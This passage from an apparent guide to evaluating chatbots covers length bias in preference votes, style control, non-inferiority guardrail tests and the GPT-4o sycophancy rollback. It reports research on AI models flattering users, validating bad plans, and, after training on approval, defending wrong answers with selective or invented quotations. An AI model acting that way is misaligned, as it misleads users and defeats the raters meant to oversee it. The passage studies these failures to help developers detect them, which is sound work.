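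The adjusted win rate is also less certain. With 1,000 independent votes, the 95% interval is 52.4% to 58.6% for the overall win rate and 49.2% to 55.8% for the adjusted one. The second interval is wider because half the weight falls on the 300 comparisons in which the new model wrote less.

The split alone doesn't prove that raters reward length. The new model might write more on hard prompts and also be better at them. Suppose it won 60% of hard prompts and 45% of easy ones regardless of length, and wrote the longer answer on every hard prompt and no easy one. The split by length would show the same win rates. An analyst can check by splitting the votes by type of prompt as well as by length, but the groups soon become too small. Ten types of prompt and two lengths make 20 groups, and if 1,000 votes were spread evenly over them, each win rate would have an interval of about ±14 points.

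### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

With many models and several features of style, it is more practical to estimate all the effects together. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced Arena's method, style control, in August 2024. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

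The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, z is the difference in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) divided by the total for both answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The software estimates the γs from the votes, as in Arena's correction for position bias. The difference between two models' scores then predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

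The earlier example needs only one style term. Let z be 1 when the new model's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The new model's win rates in these two cases, 60% and 45%, correspond to log-odds of 0.405 and −0.201. The gap between the models' scores is the average of the two log-odds, 0.10, and γ is half the difference between them, 0.30. A gap of 0.10 corresponds to a win rate of 52.5%, or 18 rating points, down from 38 before the adjustment. With γ at 0.30, the longer answer would win 57.5% of the time if the two models were equally good.

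When Li and colleagues applied the method to Arena's votes, length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Arena still uses style control, and its open-source ranking code includes the extra terms. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

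These models contain no measure of accuracy, so they can't show whether long answers win because they are more often right. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) added one by having an AI model score the accuracy of every answer in about 128,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 on a scale from 0 to 10. Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, mainly because people reject bad answers. If two answers are otherwise alike, a typical user has a 73% chance of picking one scored 7 over one scored 3, but only a 57% chance of picking one scored 10 over one scored 7.

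An answer one standard deviation longer, or roughly three times as long in these data, wins 60% of the time. By these estimates, an answer that scored 7 for accuracy would beat a perfect one slightly more than half the time if it were that much longer. The accuracy scores also contain errors. A second AI judge put about 81% of answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high) as the first, and the two often disagreed about answers in the middle. Errors like these tend to make accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

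### When the extra length is useful

Adjusting for length can remove a real gain. Warning against taking a medicine with alcohol makes an answer about that medicine both longer and better. If the new model improved mainly by adding such warnings, style control would attribute some of that improvement to style. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that writing out the steps for a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Measuring accuracy helps only partly, because a short answer can be accurate and still leave out something the user needed.

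In the example, the 52.5% win rate is therefore the better estimate of quality if the extra text is padding, and the 55.5% is better if the extra text made the answers good, so a developer should publish both.

HealthBench scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, whether or not it is more useful, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives each HealthBench score with and without an adjustment for length. The adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. On the main test, it subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above that length and adds the same amount for every 500 below it. The rate is 3.92 points on the Hard version, 0.20 on Consensus and 1.47 on Professional, which covers clinicians' uses.

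| Test | Unadjusted score | Length-adjusted score | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.9 → 52.1 | 51.4 → 55.0 | 1,922 → 1,514 |
| HealthBench Hard | 21.3 → 27.1 | 22.9 → 31.4 | 1,794 → 1,450 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.6 → 95.3 | 94.7 → 95.5 | 1,919 → 1,511 |
| HealthBench Professional | 40.7 → 56.6 | 38.4 → 54.0 | 2,775 → 2,894 |

In each cell, the first number is for GPT-5.5 Instant and the second is for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol improved on all four tests with or without the adjustment, but the size of its gain on the main test depends heavily on the adjustment. The gain is 1.2 points without it and 3.6 with it, so two-thirds of the adjusted gain is credit for writing less.

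That credit assumes Sol would have scored about 2.9 points higher if it had written 2,000 characters instead of 1,514. OpenAI has some basis for this, because it estimated the penalties by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. This is better evidence than comparing answers that happened to differ in length, because the model and questions stay the same when the setting changes. But OpenAI fits one straight line to each test, which gives every extra 500 characters the same value, even though adding a missing warning is worth more than repeating one.

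### Changing one feature at a time

An editing experiment can help show whether raters preferred the new model's answers for their padding or their useful detail. An editor shortens the new model's answers to the length of the old model's, keeping every fact and warning. Raters then compare the old model's answers with either the original new answers or the shortened ones, chosen at random. If the originals win 60% of the time and the shortened versions win 59%, the extra words had little effect on raters' preference. If the shortened versions win only 50%, the preference depended on the extra words, and someone with relevant knowledge should check whether the editor cut anything useful.

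A good second test is the opposite edit, padding the old model's answers with text that adds nothing. If the padded answers win more votes, raters are rewarding length for its own sake. The editor can also test formatting by removing headings and bold text, and flattery by removing compliments. An AI model can do the editing, but someone needs to check a sample, since a model that removes compliments might also remove a polite correction. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 55% one with 80% power takes about 1,600 independent votes for each version.

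Reading samples takes less work than running a test and can turn up reasons that nobody thought to test. A developer could draw 100 of the new model's wins and 100 of its losses at random, hide which model wrote which answer, and have readers record the main difference in each pair. If 30 of the 100 wins differ only in tone, the share among all wins is probably between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to decide what to test next. The wins in which the new model was factually wrong deserve the closest reading. Someone has to check the facts to find them, because readers may well miss the same errors that voters missed.

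Developers can also ask voters for their reasons, but people often don't know why they liked an answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants frequently described a flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" when it had merely repeated their views.

### Whether people prefer flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Cheng and colleagues found that it was common in 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people to find out how users respond to it.

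In the most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed the person's actions, or to one that disapproved. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point.

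In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Each person read one reply, and the effects were larger. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. One of these experiments varied warmth separately from agreement. A friendly, human-like style had no significant effect on how far people thought they were in the right, so the agreement changed their judgement, not the warmth.

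These experiments had no neutral chatbot, and people may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people describe a personal situation and chat briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

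The harm looks smaller when the sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In another of their experiments, with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with one of the chatbots. Those with the sycophantic one rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not change detectably. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical chatbot encouraging people to apologise, but this isn't certain because the two teams measured different outcomes.

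Making a model more sycophantic doesn't always raise its ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one with no instructions about sycophancy, and three instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or extremely sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the extremely sycophantic version 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point satisfaction scale, they rated the objective version 0.64 points lower than the ordinary one, but their ratings of the ordinary and extremely sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

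The lack of a difference is as worrying as the preference for agreement, because a developer could make an ordinary chatbot much more sycophantic and user ratings might barely move. But with about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest difference. They also can't say whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its tone, since the instructions changed both. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the four versions to improve their emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

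Warning people about sycophancy doesn't seem to stop it from influencing them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered study of 2,800 people that tested different labels above a sycophantic chatbot. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but not its effect on their judgement of a personal dispute. Developers who train on user ratings can also pass the bias on to the next model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the kind of post-training that uses human ratings, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in preference data carries over to the reward model and then changes how the trained model behaves.

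### Wrong answers that win votes

People can also prefer a wrong answer because it is convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such answers more common. In one task, a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the model to score well on a reward model built from Arena votes, then gave human evaluators three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The evaluators had the story and earned more for correct decisions.

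The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 9.4 percentage points after the training, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented quotations. In a programming task, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

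A later check of the code weakened these findings. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the model usually couldn't have known the right answer. The reward model never saw the story at all, so it could score arguments only on how good they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, the answers became more accurate as the reward rose. But they repeated only one version of the story task and did not rerun the human evaluation.

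Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. That is a fair reason to study such conditions, but the paper had presented the result as a consequence of standard training and not mentioned the cuts. The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that training can teach a model to sound right when neither it nor its reward model has the information needed to find the right answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

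*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on human feedback, a model received the top rating for more than 80% of its answers, well above its earlier rate. On one of the paper's tests, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements that give a false impression.

A developer can test whether its new model's lead depends on raters missing errors by giving some raters a verified list of the errors in each answer. If ordinary raters prefer the new model 56% of the time, but raters with the list prefer it only 50% of the time, the lead comes from errors that ordinary raters missed and that would have changed their votes.

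### User choice as a standard

Some developers and researchers regard users' choices as the best standard available, because only the user knows what a request is for. An annotator following guidelines may favour an answer full of cautions when the user has already heard them from a doctor. Guidelines also impose one organisation's tastes on everyone. Arena argues that evaluations should reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". Voters also reward accuracy more than any other feature that Fradkin and colleagues measured. And a chatbot that makes a user less willing to apologise does not necessarily leave them worse off. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people described their own conflicts, and some may have been in the right.

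The opposing view is that a quick choice often fails to serve the user's own goals. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal situation, people said they wanted emotional support and validation much more from friends and family than from AI. Yet a majority in the later experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted from AI, but participants in their own experiment gave the lowest ratings to the version that best resisted false claims. On this view, we can fault the votes without imposing an outside standard, because they conflict with what users say they want.

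People's stated preferences are also an imperfect guide. It is easy to praise truthfulness in a survey, and someone who asks for blunt advice may find that it doesn't help. It makes more sense to decide which evidence to trust for each task.

Users' choices are strongest as evidence when users can soon see whether an answer worked, as with code, or when their own taste is what matters, as with a birthday message they plan to send. Their choices are weak evidence when they lack the knowledge or time to check an answer, as with most medical and legal questions or a summary of a long document. For these tasks, grading by an expert or against a list of criteria is more reliable.

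Users' preferences are hardest to explain when the conversation is about a personal conflict. Users know far more about the situation than any annotator, but they also have a reason to prefer the answer that takes their side. An expert reading the conversation has only the user's account. A developer can learn more by measuring how often the model endorses conduct that most people would condemn, and by asking users later whether the advice helped.

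### Disagreement behind the average

Even where users are the right judges, they don't all want the same thing. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that an Arena voter with average tastes prefers an answer with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but that 42% of voters prefer the answer without the table. About 46% dislike emojis. Voters agree more about length, and only 9% prefer shorter answers, although the advantage of a longer answer depends on the prompt.

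These differences are large enough to change which model is best for a given user. Fradkin and colleagues compared ten models and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro suited the average user best, but that 53% of users would do better with one of the other nine. They simulated a system that got an answer from each model and picked the answer that best fitted the user's tastes and the prompt. Its choice beat Gemini's answer 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a system that used only the prompt. Telling Gemini what the user liked worked about as well as choosing among the ten models, with a win rate of 68% on a smaller set of prompts.

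All these win rates are predicted from the estimated tastes, and no one voted on the results. The models are also old now. Fradkin and colleagues could not follow individual voters from one comparison to the next, so some apparent differences between people may be changes in what the same person wanted from day to day. The variation still matters when reporting a single win rate, because a new model that uses more tables could win 54% of the time while making the chatbot worse for four users in ten. A setting that lets people turn tables off might help more users than the new model does.

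A developer that personalises a chatbot from past votes could raise its win rate while giving some users less accurate answers. By the same estimates, 16% of users give accuracy no weight when they vote, although some of that may be error by the AI judge. The simulated system that had access to each user's tastes won more often than Gemini, but the models it picked scored lower on standard tests of ability, averaging 63 compared with Gemini's 70.

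## Testing what a preferred model must not make worse

A developer who tracked only the win rate would not notice that a personalised system was picking less capable models. Guardrail metrics can reveal the loss of capability if the developer decides before the test which metrics to track and how large a loss would stop the release.

### Choosing guardrails and setting limits

Experimenters usually pick guardrails by asking what a change is likely to damage. Most additions to a web page slow it down, so loading time is usually a guardrail at Bing and MSN. Dmitriev and colleagues expect small slowdowns and generally forbid only large ones. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives the example of a Spotify team that wants people to play more music and uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, because listeners may just be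 switching from podcasts to music.

A team can avoid a bad result by leaving out the metric it expects to fail. Spotify therefore requires every experiment to include guardrail metrics for app stability, core engagement and the part of the app that it changes.

Teams need to set the limit before the test, because almost any loss can seem tolerable next to a gain they have already seen. In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI said that the faster of its two main models did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests of threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. It also said that another of its models scored about as badly on the first test, and that its researchers judged the failures on the second to be of low severity. Both may be good reasons to release the model, but OpenAI gave no limit set in advance, so readers can't tell how large a loss would have stopped the launch.

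According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), Airbnb's system flags an experiment if a guardrail metric falls by more than a preset threshold. It also flags tests that are too small, such as those with a standard error more than 0.8 times the threshold. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, it flags any statistically significant fall, however small. The system flags about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stops about five of them after discussion.

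### Guardrails for a chatbot

Training on human preferences can reward a model for sounding confident, agreeing with the user and keeping the conversation going. A chatbot's guardrails should cover the harms these behaviors can cause.

| Guardrail | What to count | How a bad model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Wrong claims, and answers with a serious error | Say very little |
| Sycophancy | Replies that endorse a false claim or a bad plan | Disagree with everyone |
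| Appropriate refusal | Harmful requests that the model fulfils | Refuse everything |
| Emotional reliance | Replies that encourage users to depend on the chatbot instead of other people | Be cold to anyone who is upset |
| Users in crisis | Replies that fall short of criteria written by clinicians | Send a helpline number to anyone who sounds sad |

Because of the last column, each guardrail needs a second measurement. For example, the developer should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it contradicts users who are right.

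An AI model usually counts the failures, and it makes mistakes. People who checked the AI grader OpenAI used to measure GPT-5's factual accuracy agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI traced a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. Someone should therefore read a sample of both the failures and the passes before acting on a score. A developer who investigates only bad scores will find the grader's false alarms but not the harms it missed.

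An average can also hide harm to a minority of users. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Bing test that was meant to raise revenue without showing more ads. Ads per page fell by 0.6% overall, but this average combined a 2.3% fall on pages that users returned to with the back button and a 0.3% rise on the first page of results, which mattered more. Bing decided that the test had missed its goal.

Sycophancy varies a lot by topic. In a 2026 study that Willison quotes, Anthropic used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Suppose relationships make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations, and a new model raises the sycophancy rate in those conversations from 25% to 35%. The overall rate would rise by only half a point, within a one-point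 limit. A developer should set separate limits for the topics where bad advice does the most damage.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explains in unusual detail why it launched the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases. Microsoft advises experimenters to break a complex change into simple ones and test each, which helps show what each part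 does. OpenAI's experience shows that developers also need to test the combination for the harms they care about.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop launches. No launch test measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the numbers and launched because of the positive signals from users.

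*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language.

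The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to three employees cited in the Times report, the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, in which case part of the fault lay in how OpenAI recorded objections.

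OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that it flattered them excessively. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious faults, including replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

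OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural issues, such as problems with hallucination, deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", and add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

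### What a sycophancy test would have caught

A sycophancy test could have been quite small. Suppose a developer writes prompts in which users describe poor plans or mistaken beliefs, and the old version endorses them 15% of the time. If the new version does so 25% of the time, about 250 prompts per version give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. OpenAI hasn't published how much more sycophantic the April update was, so outsiders can't be sure it would have failed such a test. But users noticed the change within hours, which suggests it was large. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

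Comparing HH only with its predecessor would have missed part of the problem. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to the Times report, GG was one of them. If a developer only limits how much each update may lose, a model can still get worse slowly. For example, five updates that each lose 0.9 points would all pass a one-point limit, but together they would lose 4.5 points. A developer should therefore also set a limit that stays the same across releases, such as endorsing no more than 10% of the bad plans in the test.

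### How much weight testers deserve

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, sympathises with OpenAI's decision. In Lambert's view, developers probably had hundreds of measurements to check, and AI researchers are used to trusting numbers over impressions. Slightly odd models are also common and can be very hard to diagnose. If a company cancelled every release that felt strange to someone, it might never release anything.

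Lambert nonetheless quotes a rule from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, that when anecdotes and data disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the data tend to measure the wrong thing. The rule applies well to GPT-4o, because the favourable data could not show whether the testers were right. It is too strong as a general rule, since people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others.

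Suppose that 5% of candidates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers object to 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. An objection then raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 17%. A good A/B result would lower that probability only if faulty models were less likely than sound ones to get one. Users tend to rate sycophantic answers highly, so a sycophantic model is at least as likely as a sound one to do well in an A/B test. HH was also the users' favourite among several candidates. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, choosing the one users liked best would have favoured the more flattering ones.

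A 17% chance of a serious fault is too low to cancel a release but high enough to delay one. The developer can ask testers to describe the fault, write a few hundred prompts that should reveal it, and compare the old and new versions on those prompts. Testers could also judge the two versions without knowing which is which. If the developer records the testers' objections at every launch, it can eventually replace the invented 80% and 20% with rates from their actual record.

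### How OpenAI has measured sycophancy since

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI tested it for sycophancy on conversations resembling those of real users and scored each reply, with a lower score meaning less sycophancy. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's faster model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040.

OpenAI also used scores of this kind as a reward in training GPT-5, so the model might still flatter users in ways that the scoring misses. OpenAI's figures from early A/B tests are better evidence, because the prompts came from real users. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether it used the same scoring method in the A/B tests. If it used the same method, both results would leave out any flattery that the method misses.

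In October 2025 OpenAI published new tests of emotional reliance and responses to mental-health problems. It had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on an update to GPT-5, and reported that replies falling short of its desired behaviour had become 65–80% less common. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not explained why it chose these problems rather than others, such as substance abuse, or described in detail how it identified bad exchanges. Without that detail, outsiders can't check the definition of a bad exchange, which the guardrail depends on.

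OpenAI's August 2026 report on an update to GPT-5.6 has sections on false claims, emotional reliance and self-harm but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may well have tested for sycophancy before the launch, but its published safety tests don't include a result, so users can't check whether the update made sycophancy worse.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Developers often report that a new model is "comparable" to the old one because a test found no statistically significant difference. A small test rarely finds one, even when the new model is clearly worse. Suppose the old model answers 90% of factual questions correctly and the new one 87%. A test that asks each model 500 questions has about a one-in-three chance of showing a significant difference.

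Dmitriev and colleagues describe an MSN test in which page views per user rose by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. A change of that size would matter to MSN's business, but the test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. The result was therefore not evidence that page views had stayed the same.

A non-inferiority test solves this problem by putting the burden of proof on the new model. The developer chooses the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by at least that much. The new model passes only if the data rule this out. If d is the measured change, with negative values meaning worse, and Δ is the margin, it passes when

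d − 1.96 × SE > −Δ

In other words, the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above −Δ. With a margin of one point, the results look like this:

| Measured change | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 ± 0.5 | −0.9 to +0.1 | No | Yes |
| −0.4 ± 0.8 | −1.2 to +0.4 | No | No |
| −0.4 ± 0.3 | −0.7 to −0.1 | Yes, worse | Yes |
| −1.5 ± 0.4 | −1.9 to −1.1 | Yes, worse | No |

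A developer who reported only significance would describe the first two rows in the same way, although the second is consistent with a loss of more than a point. Non-inferiority tests also give developers a reason to use more prompts. Using fewer widens the interval, which makes the model more likely to fail a non-inferiority test but makes "no significant difference" easier to achieve.

The third row is a harder case, because the new model is almost certainly worse, but by less than the developer said it would accept. Spotify's rule would block that change. According to Schultzberg and colleagues, Spotify recommends releasing a change only if at least one success metric significantly improves, every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test, no metric gets significantly worse, and no check on the experiment itself fails, such as the one for missing users. The rule is sensible when a significant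 decline might be the first sign of a bug. But a very large test can detect trivial losses, and a developer with millions of observations might reasonably investigate such a loss and release the model anyway.

Airbnb's flagging system is more lenient than a non-inferiority test. With a threshold of one point, the system would not flag a change of −0.4 ± 1.5 on most metrics, because the estimate is above −1 and the standard error is just under 0.8. The true loss could still be 1.9 points. This leniency may be acceptable for deciding which of many website changes to discuss, but it is weak protection against a chatbot giving worse answers to people in crisis.

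The number of questions a non-inferiority test needs depends mainly on the margin, Δ. If the two models are really equal, the rule of thumb for A/B tests, n = 16σ²/δ², applies with Δ in place of δ. For accuracy near 90% and a margin of one point, each model must answer about 14,400 questions to have an 80% chance of passing. If the new model is truly 0.4 points worse, only 0.6 points of the margin remain, and the number rises to about 40,000. Giving both models the same questions usually lowers these numbers.

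### Passing several guardrails at once

A good model can easily fail one of several guardrails by chance. If a new model is exactly as good as the old one on five independent guardrails, and each test has 80% power, the probability that it passes all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten, the probability is under 11%. A developer with this many guardrails will either reject most of its good models or start to ignore failures.

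Larger tests are the remedy. To have at least an 80% chance of passing everything, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the acceptable 20% chance of failure equally among the G guardrails and the success metric:

chance of failure allowed per test = 0.2 / (G + 1)

With five guardrails, each test must fail by chance no more than 3.3% of the time, so it must have 96.7% power. That requires about 1.8 times as many observations as 80% power.

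A developer can add non-inferiority tests without using a stricter significance threshold, because a model must pass all of them. A model that has lost the full margin on accuracy has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the accuracy test, however many other tests there are. Spotify does use a stricter threshold when it searches many metrics for significant declines, which makes real declines harder to detect. A developer should therefore give the most serious harms their own non-inferiority tests, with enough data, rather than rely on a general search for declines.

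### The problem of rare harms

The worst outcomes are too infrequent for an ordinary A/B test to measure. If an event happens in a share p of conversations, the variance is about p. To detect a 20% rise with 80% power, each version needs about

n = 16p / (0.2p)² = 400/p

conversations. A doubling takes only about 24/p.

| Frequency of the event | Conversations per version to detect a 20% rise | Conversations per version to detect a doubling |
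|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 million | 240,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 million | 2.4 million |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 50,000 users per version, that would be about 35 people in each group. If a new model raised the number by 20%, to 42, the test would have only about a 12% chance of finding a significant rise. Yet 0.07% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time is 560,000, and a 20% rise would add more than 100,000 people.

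OpenAI has enough users to run a far larger test, but it would still have to find the harmful conversations. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it flags 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. A 20% rise in the harm adds only 18 flags to nearly 1,100. Detecting that increase would take about 54 million conversations per version, instead of the 4 million needed if every conversation were classified correctly. If people read the flagged conversations and discarded the false ones, the test would need only about 4.4 million per version. They would have to read roughly 4,800 conversations for each version, which is feasible for a large company.

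A large test also exposes more people to a model that may be worse. If the 20% rise is real, a test with 4 million conversations per version produces about 80 extra harmful conversations. Developers should therefore look for severe harms offline first, using prompts chosen because models often fail on them. If the old model fails on 10% of these prompts, detecting a 20% rise in failures takes about 3,600 prompts per version. However, failure rates on difficult prompts do not measure how often real users experience the harm.

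Some offline tests use more typical prompts. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated how often the model would break its content rules in ordinary use. It warned that user traffic changes over time and that real conversations are hard to reconstruct accurately. In earlier research, it could predict whether a model's actual rates of rule-breaking would rise very significantly. Such forecasts could probably detect a tripling in the rate of a harm, but there is little reason to trust them to detect a 20% rise.

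Finding no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If reviewers read n independent conversations and find no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean conversations, it could be 1 in 1,000. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests: an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

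### GPT-5.6 and self-harm

In August 2026, an offline test and an online test of the same guardrail gave conflicting results. OpenAI was replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. For the offline test, OpenAI simulated difficult users who adapted to the model's replies over long conversations, and measured the share of the model's messages that followed its policies.

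| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

OpenAI reported that Sol's decline on the self-harm test was statistically significant, and called Sol "largely comparable" to the June version on the other two tests. But its online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three topics. OpenAI released the models and said it would keep monitoring them and investigate the discrepancy.

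The offline result is good evidence that Sol handles this kind of conversation worse than the June version did. The share of messages that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Chance probably doesn't explain the increase, although the June version may have scored well partly by luck, which would make both new models look worse by comparison. Sol still scored higher than the 85.2% from May. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the result doesn't mean that Sol gives a harmful reply in 10% of real conversations about self-harm.

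The decline may be specific to long conversations. On a separate test that scores only the final reply in a fixed conversation, Sol got 93.4% for self-harm and the June version got 93.7%. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could degrade in long conversations, and a Stanford psychiatrist who tested GPT-5 told the Times that it missed harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges.

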